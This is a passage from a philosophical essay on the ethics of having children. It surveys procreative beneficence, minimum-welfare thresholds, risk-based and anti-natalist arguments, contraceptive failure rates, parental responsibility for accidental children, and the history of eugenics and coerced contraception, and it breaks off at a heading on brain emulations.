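In 2001, Julian Savulescu proposed the most demanding standard, which he called procreative beneficence. He argued that parents should use whatever information they have to select, from the children they could have, one whose life they expect to go no worse than any other's would. His simplest argument concerns two embryos that seem alike except that one has a predisposition to asthma. Parents have an obvious reason to choose the embryo without the predisposition and no reason to choose the other.

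Critics replied that having a moral reason to do something does not make it a duty. Even excellent parents do not do everything that would be best for the children they already have. In the later version of the principle, in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009), parents have "a significant moral reason" to select the child who can be expected, given its genes, to have the most well-being. Weinberg (2015), in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, objects that the principle would have couples undergo expensive and uncomfortable fertility treatment just to compare embryos. She also thinks nobody has settled what the best life is, and that parents who set out to get the best child may find it harder to love the child unconditionally.

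Marsh (2012) defends the principle in *Creating and Raising Humans*. He thinks that creating people raises serious Kantian moral problems and that it is hard to know whether a life will be good, so he concludes that people who have children anyway should at least try to have the best-off child they can.

Procreative beneficence ranks the children a couple could have, but it sets no minimum for how good a child's life must be. If all of a couple's embryos had a terrible disease, the couple could use the principle to decide which to choose but not whether to choose any.

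### The three children compared

Each cell in the table assumes that the parents know what the child's condition or circumstances will be.

| Standard | Tay-Sachs disease | Extreme poverty | Deaf, with loving parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life worth living | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Mill's ordinary chances | Wrong | Permitted where most children are as poor | Permitted if a desirable life is about as likely as usual |
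| Decent minimum | Wrong | Wrong by Purdy's list | Permitted |
| Best expected life | Wrong if a healthier child is possible | Wait if waiting would help | Have a hearing child if possible, and if hearing would make the life better |

All four standards count against creating a child with Tay-Sachs disease, though two need some interpretation. A baby with the disease enjoys food and company in its first months, so some of its interests are met. By Feinberg's test, the birth is wrong only if those early pleasures are too slight to matter. Procreative beneficence rules it out only because two carriers can usually have a healthy child, since their risk in each pregnancy is one in four.

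The standards differ most over having a child in extreme poverty. Purdy's list rules it out. Steinbock and McClamrock's wording allows it if the child would still have a decent chance of happiness. The 2009 version of procreative beneficence concerns only a child's genes, so it gives poor parents no reason to wait until they are better off. Savulescu's original wording does give them a reason to wait if they expect their finances to improve.

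In 2002 a deaf couple in the United States told a newspaper that they had chosen a sperm donor with a long family history of deafness because they hoped for a deaf child. Only the principle of procreative beneficence counts against their choice. Savulescu and Kahane treat disability as something that makes life go worse in particular circumstances, so in principle deafness might not be a disability for a child in a signing community. In most places, though, a deaf child can talk to few people outside that community and has fewer jobs to choose from.

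Some people reply that the disadvantages of deafness come from a society that doesn't sign, and that nobody would tell a mixed-race couple to select their whitest embryo. Weinberg thinks this debate about the source of a disadvantage is beside the point. A child is not comforted to learn that most people cannot talk to her because of social arrangements. The comparison with race is still a problem for procreative beneficence. If dark skin lowers well-being in a racist society, the principle seems to recommend the lighter embryo, unless it excludes the effects of prejudice. If it does exclude them, its defenders must also explain how much of the disadvantage of deafness to exclude.

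### Judging parents of the past

Calling a life "bad by present standards" raises the question of whether it was wrong to have children before those standards existed. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, collected death rates from hunter-gatherer groups and historical societies and found that, on average, about 27 per cent of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. The United Nations estimates that about 4 per cent of children worldwide now die before the age of five. In the United States the figure is 0.65 per cent, according to Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*.

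Suppose a fixed standard requires that a child have at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching fifteen. Hardly any population met it before the twentieth century, so by that standard nearly all parents before then did wrong, as do some in the poorest countries now. Many people will take that as proof that the standard is too high. But if the standard changes over time, creating a child with an even chance of dying young could be permissible in 1700 and wrong in 2000. Anyone who defends a changing standard has to explain why the date should matter, since dying of diphtheria was just as bad for a child in 1700.

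One possible reason is that people in 1700 could not prevent diphtheria. This affects what they owed a child who already existed, because nobody has a duty to give a vaccine that has not been invented. It bears less directly on whether to conceive, because parents can always spare a child an incurable disease by not having the child, but what medicine can prevent still changes how bad a child's prospects are. In January 1994, Steinbock and McClamrock judged that a woman with HIV did wrong if she knowingly conceived, because the risk of infecting the child was 20 to 30 per cent and AIDS was invariably fatal. Later that year, a trial found that the drug zidovudine cut transmission by about two-thirds, and current treatment brings it below 2 per cent. By the same principle, a woman with HIV who has access to treatment no longer does wrong by conceiving.

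A better reason is that many parents today have more alternatives. A couple in 1700 could avoid the risk of a child dying young only by having no children, because waiting ten years would have left the risk much the same. A couple in a rich country today whose child would face such a risk can often avoid it by waiting, taking a test or seeing a doctor. Weinberg makes a similar point about two present-day couples. Mary and Joseph are American college students who are careless about birth control. If they waited two years, they would be much more likely to finish their degrees and raise a child in reasonable comfort. Bob and Barbara, both 33, are low-paid home health aides whose children will never be middle class. Weinberg thinks the students should wait but the aides may have a child, because the aides' only alternative is to remain childless. She objects to fixed minimums because they are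 too low for parents who could easily do better and too high for parents who cannot.

However, a couple can lack better alternatives in any period. If the couple in 1700 did nothing wrong because no better-off child was possible, the same is true of a couple today who will always live in extreme poverty. The standard for how well a life goes can still be fixed. Most children in 1700 could have had bad lives by that standard without their parents having broken a duty, because a duty also depends on what people would have to give up to fulfil it.

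The remaining reason is that some disadvantages depend on what other people have. Weinberg notes that dyslexia matters much less in a farming society than in one where everybody has to read. Archard's *Wrongful Life* quotes Steinbock's earlier description of the minimum as the decent existence "to which all citizens are entitled", which ties the standard to a child's fellow citizens. Purdy allows parents to aim at "health normal for that culture", even if it is inadequate by some outside standard.

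Vance argues that comparison with what is normal works for some deprivations and not for others. Nobody thinks it is a misfortune to be born without wings. If no human being had legs, people would have arranged the world differently, and lacking them would not be a misfortune either. Similarly, leaving school at ten is a serious disadvantage in a modern city but none in a village without a school. But chronic pain is bad however many people have it, and hunger is just as unpleasant when everybody goes hungry. Purdy's remark about normal health therefore seems too lenient where the normal condition is painful. Early death is partly relative, since society does not leave behind people who die at fifty if most others do too, but they still lose the same years.

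### What poor and disabled people report

Some of the disagreement about thresholds is about how good lives in poverty are, and surveys give some evidence on this. *High Life Satisfaction Reported among Small-Scale Societies with Low Incomes* (Galbraith and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities, most with estimated cash incomes below $1,000 a year per person. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about the same as in many rich countries. People in such communities often grow or catch much of their food, however, so a low cash income does not necessarily mean they go hungry. In the *World Happiness Report* (2025), people in Afghanistan rated their lives at about 1.4 out of 10. War and repression explain part of that low rating, so it does not isolate the effect of poverty.

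The evidence on disability is also mixed. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people, and just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. That share is far higher than most outsiders would guess, but lower than among people without disabilities. The Office for National Statistics (2022), in *Outcomes for Disabled People in the UK*, reported that disabled people of working age rated their well-being worse than non-disabled people did on all its measures, including life satisfaction.

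Adaptation complicates both sets of results. People who live with hunger or a disability for years often come to rate their lives more highly than others expect. Some have developed skills, friendships and interests that make their lives better. Others may simply have stopped hoping for much, in which case a rating of 7 means less than it would from someone with higher hopes. The rating alone doesn't distinguish these cases. But someone born deaf, unlike someone who goes deaf at forty, has no earlier hearing life to adapt from, so it is not easy to dismiss high satisfaction among people born deaf as resignation. Adaptation can also be incomplete. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed people in Germany and Britain who became disabled and found that their satisfaction fell and mostly stayed down.

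Surveys also miss the people whose lives went worst. They generally interview adults, so they leave out children who died of hunger or infection and children with Tay-Sachs disease. Where a tenth of children die young, high satisfaction among adults may be good evidence that survivors' lives are worth living, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects of a child not yet conceived.

Marsh considers the more general worry, also discussed by Benatar and Harman, that people are biased towards thinking their lives are good. He concludes that such biases make it harder to know that lives are good, but do not show that lives are bad. *Pessimism and Procreation* argues that people's approval of having come into existence matters even if their lives are not in fact good for them. Someone watching a meteor shower might wake his sick father to see it. The father will be worse off for losing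 sleep, but the son knows that he will be glad to have seen it, and that can make it permissible to wake him. Similarly, parents may have children whom they can reasonably expect to approve of having been created.

This would make the survey answers relevant directly, not only as evidence of well-being. But the son knows what his father values, while parents know nothing yet about their child's values. Also, if approval were enough, Kavka's couple would be permitted to have their slave child as long as the child would be glad to be alive.

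### Which risks it is reasonable to accept

Parents choose a set of risks for their child rather than a particular life. Weinberg assesses these risks with a thought experiment adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which you choose rules about having children without knowing which person you will be. You do know the relevant facts, including how likely each condition is and how it affects people's lives. The rules you choose will apply to your parents when they have you, and to you when you want children. If you forbid teenagers to have children, you will not have a teenage mother, but you will not be allowed to become a teenage parent either.

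The resulting principle permits people to have a child if it would not be irrational for them to accept the risk they impose on the child as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children under the same conditions. Accepting a risk is irrational only if everyone has decisive reasons to avoid it. Hot-air ballooning is not irrational, because some people love it and accidents are rare, but trying heroin is. A separate rule requires parents to want to raise, love and nurture the child, so that they do not have it purely for someone else's sake.

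The test takes into account how much parents would lose by not having the child. Weinberg notes that a woman's chance of carrying a foetus with Down's syndrome rises from about one in 200 at 36 to one in 100 at 39. Whether she may wait depends on that increase, how the condition would affect a child, and how much the three years would help her career. A couple in their mid-forties who already have four children face a risk above 5 per cent and would lose little by stopping, so Weinberg thinks having a fifth would probably be wrong. She also thinks a 1 per cent risk of schizophrenia might be acceptable for a first child but not for a fifth. The burden of giving up sex also counts if birth control is unavailable and a couple has no other way to avoid a birth. The test therefore supports the claim that access to contraception can make it wrong to have a child when it would otherwise have been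 permissible.

In *The Risk of a Lifetime*, a review that shares its title with Weinberg's book, Jensen reports how Weinberg applies her view. Carriers of Tay-Sachs disease and people with Huntington's disease may not risk passing on their condition. Colour-blindness and depression do not rule out having a child. Poor parents may probably have one or two children, because family life is worth so much to them, but not six. In an interview for Quartz's *When is it immoral to have children?*, Weinberg said that it does seem immoral to have a child in abject poverty, with malnourishment and no clean water or basic health care. So she would permit many poor families to have a child, but not the parents in the case of extreme poverty described above.

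Parfit had objected to this kind of thought experiment because it assumes that you will exist whichever rules you choose. He compared this to assuming that you are a man while choosing rules that disadvantage women. Weinberg replies that women, unlike people who never exist, can be disadvantaged. Parfit also imagined a choice between two hells. In one, many people suffer for an hour less than fifty days. In the other, a few people suffer for the full fifty. If you were sure to exist either way, you would pick the crowded hell to save yourself an hour, although it contains far more suffering. Weinberg answers that she is choosing principles rather than outcomes, and would reject any principle that led to either hell. Her reply avoids the example, but the test still doesn't account for how many people will suffer.

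Weinberg argues that severe rules could burden you even if you assume that you will exist. Banning everyone with a gene for colour-blindness from having children would apparently ensure that you were born without the gene. But scientists keep discovering new disease genes, so you might later find that you carry one and are subject to a similar ban.

Jensen complains that she never explains why a 25 per cent risk would be too high and a 5 per cent risk acceptable. A single cut-off would not suit her theory, because the acceptable risk depends on the disease and on what the parents stand to lose. But her standard of irrationality permits a wide range of risks that some sensible people would take and others would refuse.

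A more serious difficulty is that the test assumes that the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. You accept some risk at birth and gain the freedom to have children later. A child with Tay-Sachs disease bears the risk but dies long before it could use the freedom. In 1700, nearly half of all children also died too young to use it. Weinberg thinks the model is accurate because most children grow up to be prospective parents, which is true in rich countries now but was only barely true for most of history.

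### Whether ordinary risks are already too high

Vance thinks that even a healthy couple in a rich country impose too much risk on any child they have. Vance imagines a world where everyone dies at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, releases a virus without asking anyone, and it extends life to 120. He knows that it will cause a quarter of the population to suffer something horrific, such as a severe disease or constant pain. Most people will gain overall, but Vance expects readers to agree that Barry acts wrongly. Vance holds that parents do much the same to their children.

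To support the comparison, Vance lists the chances that a child born in the United States will suffer or do terrible things. They include 8.5 per cent for debilitating chronic pain, 12 per cent for being raped, 29 per cent for severe violence from a partner and 1.6 per cent for suicide. The chances on the list add up to 81.2 per cent, but many people fall into more than one category, so Vance uses "at least 25 per cent" as a cautious estimate of the share who will suffer something truly horrific.

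That figure is less cautious than it looks. About 20 points of the total are harms the child might do to others, such as rape or murder. The remaining 60.7 points include 29 for partner violence, which covers anyone a partner has ever kicked or punched. Such violence is always serious, but a single incident need not ruin a whole life. Without that item, the harms to the child add up to 31.7 points, and the share of people affected could be anywhere from 12 to 31.7 per cent, depending on how far the harms overlap. Even 12 per cent is a large risk of something terrible, and Vance's disease figures count people who are ill now, so they probably understate the lifetime risk of illness.

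The comparison with Barry is also questionable. Some of the people he infects would have had good lives until 40 but now fall ill at 30, so he leaves them worse off than they would have been. Conceiving a child does not make the child worse off in this way. Vance replies that this difference makes parents' conduct harder to justify, because Barry at least saves people from an early death, while parents, as Shiffrin argued, impose harms only to provide a pure benefit. The reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts Shiffrin's view.

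The ordinary risks of life seem acceptable by Weinberg's test, because it does not seem irrational to accept a 25 per cent chance of something terrible as a condition of one's own birth if the alternative is that nobody may have children. Vance would answer that a parent's wish for a child cannot justify the danger to the child, just as nobody may push a boulder off a blocked road towards a crowd, with a 25 per cent chance of killing or maiming someone, to reach a dream job on time. But pushing the boulder does nothing for the people it endangers, whereas parents also give the child everything good in his or her life. Risks that parents take on behalf of their existing children are a closer comparison. Vance accepts that parents may send a daughter to the Girl Scouts knowing that a few girls break an arm there, but not if one in eight would be raped. That is persuasive about scouting, partly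 because a girl who stays at home still has a good life.

Vance also argues from caution that if it is unclear whether an act is permissible, but clear that refraining is, one should refrain. Anyone with even moderate doubts about having children should therefore not have them. This principle gives no weight to what people lose by refraining. It would forbid a couple to have a child whom they very much want, and who would very probably thrive, because they could not quite refute an argument against it. Vance does allow that having children could become permissible if people greatly reduced disease, violence and poverty, and considers that a much better goal than human extinction. But people would have to have children in the meantime for anyone to benefit, and by Vance's argument each of those births would be wrong.

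## Failed contraception, lack of access and coercion

Weinberg and Vance write mostly about people who decide to have a child, but almost half the world's pregnancies are unintended. Some happen because contraception failed, and others because a woman could not get it or because her partner or government controlled what she could use.

### How often contraception fails

Researchers report two failure rates for each contraceptive method, both as the number of women per hundred who conceive in the first year of use. The perfect-use rate covers women who use the method consistently and correctly. The typical-use rate covers all women who say they are using it, including women whose pills ran out last month or whose partners wear condoms only sometimes. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved* (2017), the American typical-use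 figures come from a 2006–2010 national survey.

*Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* compares those figures with failure rates among women in Utah who could choose any method for free. The rows for no method and withdrawal come from UpToDate's *Contraception* (2020), a reference table for doctors.

| Method | Perfect use | Typical use | Salt Lake study |
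|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 85 | 85 | |
| Withdrawal | 4 | 20 | |
| Male condom | 2 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Injection | 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Copper IUD | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Hormonal IUD | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.4 | 1.0 |
| Female sterilisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Vasectomy | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Pill users conceive seventy times as often as women with implants, according to published figures. In Salt Lake, pill users conceived only about twice as often, because the pill failed less than expected and the implant failed more. The Salt Lake figure for condoms is very uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 11.6.

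Small yearly risks of pregnancy add up. A woman with a 7 per cent chance of conceiving each year has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one pregnancy in ten years, since her chance of avoiding pregnancy for all ten is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48 per cent. At 13 per cent a year, the typical rate for condoms, the ten-year chance of pregnancy is about 75 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the published rate for implants, it is about 1 per cent, though the Salt Lake rate would make it nearly 10 per cent.

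The figures of 52 and 75 per cent are too high because they are calculated as if every user ran the same risk every year. Suppose half of pill users are careful and have a yearly risk of 1 per cent, while the other half are careless or unusually fertile and have a risk of 13 per cent. The average in the first year is still 7 per cent, but only about 42 per cent of users conceive over ten years, because the pregnancies are concentrated among high-risk women. The risk also falls as fertility declines with age and as people get better at using a method. The lifetime risk is still considerable. According to a Guttmacher Institute fact sheet, *Contraceptive Need, Use and Preferences in the United States* (2026), American adults consider an average of 2.7 children ideal. A sexually active woman who wants that many has to use contraception for about three decades.

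A duty to avoid creating a bad life can therefore require reasonable care, but not a guarantee that no such life ever begins, which would again require abstinence. How much care is reasonable depends on what is at stake. For a couple whose child would probably have a life not worth living, typical use of the pill is not careful enough. They have good reason to choose an IUD, an implant or sterilisation, or to combine two methods. Typical condom use cuts the yearly risk of pregnancy from 85 to 13 per cent, so adding condoms should cut the pill's 7 per cent risk to about 1 per cent, if the couple's mistakes with one method are unrelated to their mistakes with the other. For a couple whose child would have a poor but worthwhile life, the pill alone may be enough, especially if the woman has had trouble with other methods.

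A couple who take this much care and conceive anyway have fulfilled their procreative duty, even if the child has the kind of life the duty is meant to prevent. Whether they should continue the pregnancy is a separate question about the ethics of abortion.

### People who cannot get contraception or cannot choose it

Women had an estimated 121 million unintended pregnancies a year in 2015–2019, or 48 per cent of all pregnancies, according to Bearak and colleagues (2020) in *Unintended Pregnancy and Abortion by Income, Region, and the Legal Status of Abortion*. The yearly rate was 34 per thousand women of reproductive age in high-income countries and 93 in low-income ones. The United Nations report *World Family Planning 2022* estimated that 164 million women wanted to avoid or delay pregnancy in 2021 but were using no contraception. Lack of contraception seems to account for more unintended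 pregnancies than contraceptive failure does. *Discontinuation, switching and contraceptive failure patterns of long-acting reversible contraceptive users*, a study of women in Kenya, cites an estimate that failure accounts for only about 30 per cent of unintended pregnancies.

According to DeGrazia and Millum, most women in low-income countries have never heard of emergency contraception. Some women in rich countries also go without contraception they want. The Guttmacher fact sheet reports that 31 per cent of American women using no contraception in 2022–2023 would have liked to use some if cost were not an issue. But in a separate 2022 survey, Americans who were not using their preferred method mentioned side effects more often than cost.

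If the duty to avoid a birth weakens as avoiding it becomes harder, a woman who cannot get modern contraception has no more of a duty than a labourer's wife had in 1800. Withdrawal is free and cuts the yearly risk of pregnancy from 85 to 20 per cent, but it depends entirely on the man.

Men often prevent women from controlling whether they conceive. The United Nations Population Fund's *My Body Is My Own* (2021) reported that only 55 per cent of women in 57 developing countries could make their own decisions about health care, contraception and sex. In a 2010 national survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 8.6 per cent of women said that a partner had at some time tried to make them pregnant against their wishes or refused to wear a condom. If a child conceived in this way has a bad life, the man, not the woman, broke the duty. Lawmakers who ban contraception, or who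 could make it affordable but choose not to, share some of the responsibility because they keep people from getting what they need to fulfil the duty.

### Who is responsible for an accidental child

A couple who did nothing wrong by conceiving may still owe the child a great deal. Millum (2008), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?*, describes Gaston and Loretta, casual acquaintances who have sex using both a condom and the pill. When Loretta becomes pregnant, Gaston offers to pay for an abortion and says he will not support a child, but she has the baby and sues him for support. He took every precaution anyone could expect of him, so it may seem unfair for him to owe as much as a man who took none.

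One answer is that Gaston owes support because he caused the child to exist. The philosopher J. L. Nelson compared accidental parents to a careful driver who hits a pedestrian. Nobody should blame the driver, but he still has to stop and help. Elizabeth Brake replied that we don't always hold people responsible like this. For example, if a blizzard makes it impossible to keep a path clear and a passer-by slips, the owner of the path is not responsible for the injury. Porter, in *Adoption Is Not Abortion-Lite* (2012), thinks Gaston is more like the driver, because the driver could have stayed at home, whereas the owner did not cause the blizzard. Porter also follows Kant, who held that parents bring a child into the world without its consent and must therefore make it as content with its condition as they can.

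Causal accounts have trouble limiting responsibility to the parents. The friend who introduced the parents also helped cause the child to exist, as did the obstetrician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017) describes Jason Hanna's solution, which exempts people who act on someone else's behalf and have good reason to expect that person to meet any resulting obligations. This excuses the obstetrician, but it also excuses most sperm donors, whom many causal theorists want to hold responsible.

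Millum raises a different objection to the view that parents owe support because they caused their child's needs. If I run over your foot, I owe you medical care even if you can easily pay for it yourself. By the same reasoning, a prosperous adult could demand support from their parents. Millum also doubts that creating a needy person is like injuring someone. A doctor who saves a patient with a drug that has side effects has to treat them only if a safer drug was available. Parents are like a doctor who had no safer drug, because they cannot have a child without needs.

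Brake thinks people acquire the full duties of parenthood only by accepting the role. She starts from a common defence of abortion, that a woman who took precautions against pregnancy has no responsibility to the foetus. If that is right, she argues, a man who took the same precautions should not automatically have a father's duties, because foreseeing a small risk of pregnancy is not agreeing to be a parent. Brake allows that people who cause a child to exist may have to ensure that it gets a minimum of care, which she calls "procreative costs". Critics reply that her view excuses fathers who walk away, and Porter treats this as a reason to reject it. Bernard Prusak argues that procreative costs come close to ordinary parental duties in practice, which would make the view less startling but also closer to its rivals.

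In her "hazmat theory" (short for "hazardous material"), Weinberg compares eggs and sperm to a pet lion, whose owner must pay for any injury it causes, however strong the cage was. In a passage quoted by Public Discourse (2016), she writes that people who put their gametes "at high risk of joining with others and growing into persons" must bear the consequences. So Gaston is responsible, but a man whose sperm is stolen is not. The theory also exempts the obstetrician, who does not risk his own gametes. However, it makes sperm donors responsible for their offspring, and Weinberg thinks they cannot pass this responsibility on, because nobody can transfer a duty to love a particular person. Her reviewer Jensen objects that a child needs a parent's love, not the love of any one individual. The lion comparison also explains a duty to compensate better than a duty to raise a child, since the lion's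 owner is not expected to love the person it injures.

Millum thinks convention turns certain acts into undertakings. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has to pay for the painting, even if he only meant to push up the price. In Britain and North America, people generally understand sex as making a man responsible for any child that results. Gaston knew this and could have abstained or reached a different understanding with a partner beforehand, so he is responsible. His duty need not be proportional to the risk he took, just as a casual promise can turn out to be burdensome. But conventions can be unjust. Under the English Poor Law of 1834, the mother of a child born outside marriage had nearly sole responsibility for it. Millum would criticise that rule for its consequences, but on his account it still affected what fathers had undertaken.

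| Source of the duty | Father who used contraception | Sperm donor | Obstetrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the child | Responsible | Disputed | Responsible unless exempted |
| Accepting the role (Brake) | Minimum care at most | Minimum care at most | Not responsible |
| Control of hazardous material (Weinberg) | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Convention (Millum) | Responsible where custom makes him so | Not responsible | Not responsible |

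Careful contraception does not reduce what Gaston owes the child, except on Brake's view. Wieland, in *Parental Obligation*, accepts that this can be unfair to parents but denies that it is unjust, because parents are uniquely able to help or harm their own children. That reason applies better to a parent who is raising a child than to Gaston, who may never meet his. Sally Sheldon, in *Unwilling Fathers and Abortion*, proposes instead that society take on more of the child's support. A child conceived by accident needs the same food and care whichever theory is true, and Sheldon's proposal would provide them without first settling the father's responsibility.

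### When fathers stopped marrying pregnant partners

If duties depend partly on convention, contraception may change them by changing the convention. *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States* (1996), by the economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz, argues that contraception had changed the convention. In 1965 about 3 per cent of white babies and 24 per cent of black babies in the United States had unmarried mothers. By 1990 the shares were 18 and 64 per cent, although contraception and abortion had become much easier to get.

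Their explanation starts from an old custom in which many women agreed to sex before marriage only on the understanding that the man would marry them if they became pregnant. Once the pill and legal abortion were available, women willing to use them no longer needed this promise, and men could more easily leave a partner who insisted on it. Women who wanted children, or who thought abortion was wrong, therefore had to give up the promise too or risk losing the relationship. Akerlof, Yellen and Katz compared these women to hand-loom weavers impoverished by the power loom. In a related model, the father feels less obliged to marry because he regards the birth as the mother's choice.

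To measure the decline of the custom, they used survey records of when women had married and given birth, and counted a marriage as "shotgun" if a first baby arrived within about seven months. They calculated that about three-quarters of the increase in first births outside marriage among white women, and about three-fifths among black women, would not have occurred if unmarried couples who conceived had still married as often in the late 1980s as in the late 1960s. They thought welfare was a poor explanation, because the real value of benefits fell for much of the time that births outside marriage were rising.

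The calculation is good evidence that shotgun marriage declined, but it cannot establish that contraception was the cause. Kane and Staiger (1996), in *Teen Motherhood and Abortion Access*, found that where access to abortion became slightly worse, births to married teenagers fell a little and births to unmarried teenagers hardly changed. If the model were right, we would expect worse access to bring back some shotgun marriages. Perhaps these small changes came too late to revive the custom after it had collapsed.

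In *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), Caitlin Myers compared states that changed their laws at different times. She found that access to abortion let many young women delay marriage and motherhood, but little sign that access to the pill did so. This weakens the part of the argument about contraception. In *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2018), Kearney and Wilson studied places where the fracking boom raised men's pay. Births rose among both married and unmarried women, but marriage did not, whereas higher pay during the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s and 1980s had brought more marriages. The comparison supports the idea that the custom had changed, but doesn't show why.

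If Akerlof, Yellen and Katz are even partly right, the argument that contraception lowers the burden of avoiding a birth is incomplete. It does so for the people who use it, but it may also worsen the prospects of children whose mothers do not, because fewer of these children can count on a father's help. Having an unmarried mother is not a sign that a child's life will be bad, however. Many unmarried parents live together, and a child may be better off without some of the marriages produced by the old custom of marrying because of a pregnancy.

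### Objections to preaching the duty

A duty can be real and still do harm when politicians, doctors or newspapers proclaim it. The people they tell not to have children are usually poor, but a poor child's prospects depend heavily on wages, schools, clinics and benefits, which voters and governments could improve. Telling a cleaner that she ought not to have a child because she cannot afford a doctor overlooks the possibility of making medical care affordable.

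A defender of the duty can reply that prospective parents have to decide in the world as it is. A father should not take his son across an unsafe bridge, even if the council is to blame for neglecting it. This is a fair reply when people have an alternative, as couples do if they could wait two years and be better off. It is much less persuasive for people who will always be poor, because they would have to give up having children altogether, while others could relieve that poverty by paying slightly more tax. If couples have a duty when prevention is easy, then by the same reasoning a rich society has a duty to improve children's prospects when it can do so cheaply. A government that ignores this duty is in a poor position to lecture parents about theirs, though children born into poverty would still suffer.

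The history of eugenics is a more serious reason for caution. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld by eight votes to one a Virginia law that let state institutions sterilise people whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. The authorities had labelled Carrie Buck feeble-minded after she had a baby at seventeen. She later said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation was Buck's daughter Vivian, then a small child, who later made her school's honour roll and died at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

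Holmes was mainly concerned with the burden on the state, so he was arguably defending a different duty, as Besant was when she wrote about the vigour of the race. But he also mentioned sparing the "unfit" from starving, and sympathy for future children helped make the policy look humane. The judges and officials were wrong about Carrie Buck's intelligence, about heredity and about the life her daughter would have. Any authority that judges in advance whose children will have bad lives can make the same kinds of mistakes, and tends to make them about people with little power to object.

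Pressure on some women not to have children continued after contraception improved. The Food and Drug Administration approved Norplant, a contraceptive implant that lasts five years, in December 1990. Two days later, an editorial in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* suggested that it could reduce the number of black children born into poverty, and proposed paying poor women to use it. The newspaper apologised after protests. In *Killing the Black Body* (1997), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts describes this episode and what followed. Legislators in several states proposed paying women on welfare to use Norplant or requiring them to use it to receive benefits, and a California judge made it a condition of probation for a woman convicted of beating her children. Some state Medicaid programmes paid to insert the implant but not to remove it early without a medical reason.

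The implant's reliability made it attractive to these officials. A woman can stop taking the pill on her own, but she needs a clinician to remove an implant. So the methods that best help a couple fulfil the duty also make it easiest for others to impose it on them. Roberts proposed "reproductive justice" as an alternative to thinking only about individual choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it covers people's ability to have and raise children as well as to avoid having them, and so it also concerns money, health care and safe surroundings.

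Asch's objection, that selecting against disability expresses contempt for disabled people, is also stronger against public campaigns than against private decisions. She distinguished a woman who does not want any child from one who wants a child but rejects this one because of a single trait. In the second case, she thought, the woman lets the trait stand in for everything else the child might be. One reply, in the encyclopedia, is that such decisions depend on each family's circumstances, and it is unclear whether they express anything about the value of disabled lives. A health ministry that puts up posters urging carriers of a condition not to have children cannot appeal to such private circumstances. People with the condition will see the posters, and some disability theorists fear that fewer such births would bring more stigma and less support for those who remain.

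Defenders often answer all these objections by saying that a moral duty need not be a legal one. That is true, and it rules out Carrie Buck's sterilisation and the judge's order. It does not rule out the editorial's proposal, which relied on payment rather than force, or public shaming, which Mill wanted. Shaming also affects the children, who learn that respectable people think they should not exist. A doctor who explains a genetic risk to a couple who ask, or a clinic that offers free contraception and removes implants on request, does more to help people fulfil the duty and humiliates them much less.

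### A right to have children

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders that covered thieves but exempted embezzlers. The Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" but did not overrule *Buck v. Bell* (1927). The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right "to marry and found a family".

DeGrazia and Millum base the right to have children on control over one's own body. They argue that adults may have sex with other consenting adults and may refuse medical treatment, including contraception and abortion. If sex leads to pregnancy, a woman may therefore carry it to term, and nobody may stop her. Because this argument does not depend on having children being especially valuable, it supports only a right against interference, not a claim to help such as free fertility treatment.

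The legal scholar John Robertson based the right instead on how much people care about having and raising children, which could also support a claim to help. Critics answer that someone who wants to be a parent can adopt. DeGrazia and Millum reply that adopting is often difficult. In the United States, children waiting for adoption from foster care are nearly eight years old on average, and only 4 per cent are under one. Couples already compete to adopt healthy babies.

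Philosophers have proposed several limits on the right to procreate. Onora O'Neill held that people exercise the right only if they intend to raise the child, or have someone else raise it, to a life at least normal for their society, so policies that restrain people without that intention do not violate the right. Like Mill's "ordinary chances", her standard varies with what is usual, and applying it would require officials to judge people's intentions before a child exists. Sarah Conly argues that having one child satisfies the interests behind the right, so a state may limit how many children people have if overpopulation is doing great harm to others. That limit protects third parties, but it would not stop someone from having one child whose life would be terrible. Benatar denies that anyone has a right to risk severe harm to a child, and gives the transmission of HIV as an example.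 He calls the moral costs of forced sterilisation and abortion "immense", but thinks milder coercion or firm counselling may sometimes be justified.

Hugh LaFollette proposed in 1980 that the state should license parents, as it already screens people who want to adopt. He wanted to prevent abuse and neglect, so he was concerned with parental duties more than procreative ones. A licensing system would need a reliable way to predict who will be a bad parent and a penalty for people who have children without a licence. A fine would take money from the child's household. Removing the baby would punish the mother most, and might leave the child in an institution. The only way to prevent unlicensed births altogether would be to force people to use contraception, be sterilised or have abortions. That would violate their rights over their own bodies, which are DeGrazia and Millum's starting point.

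## The comparison with creating brain emulations

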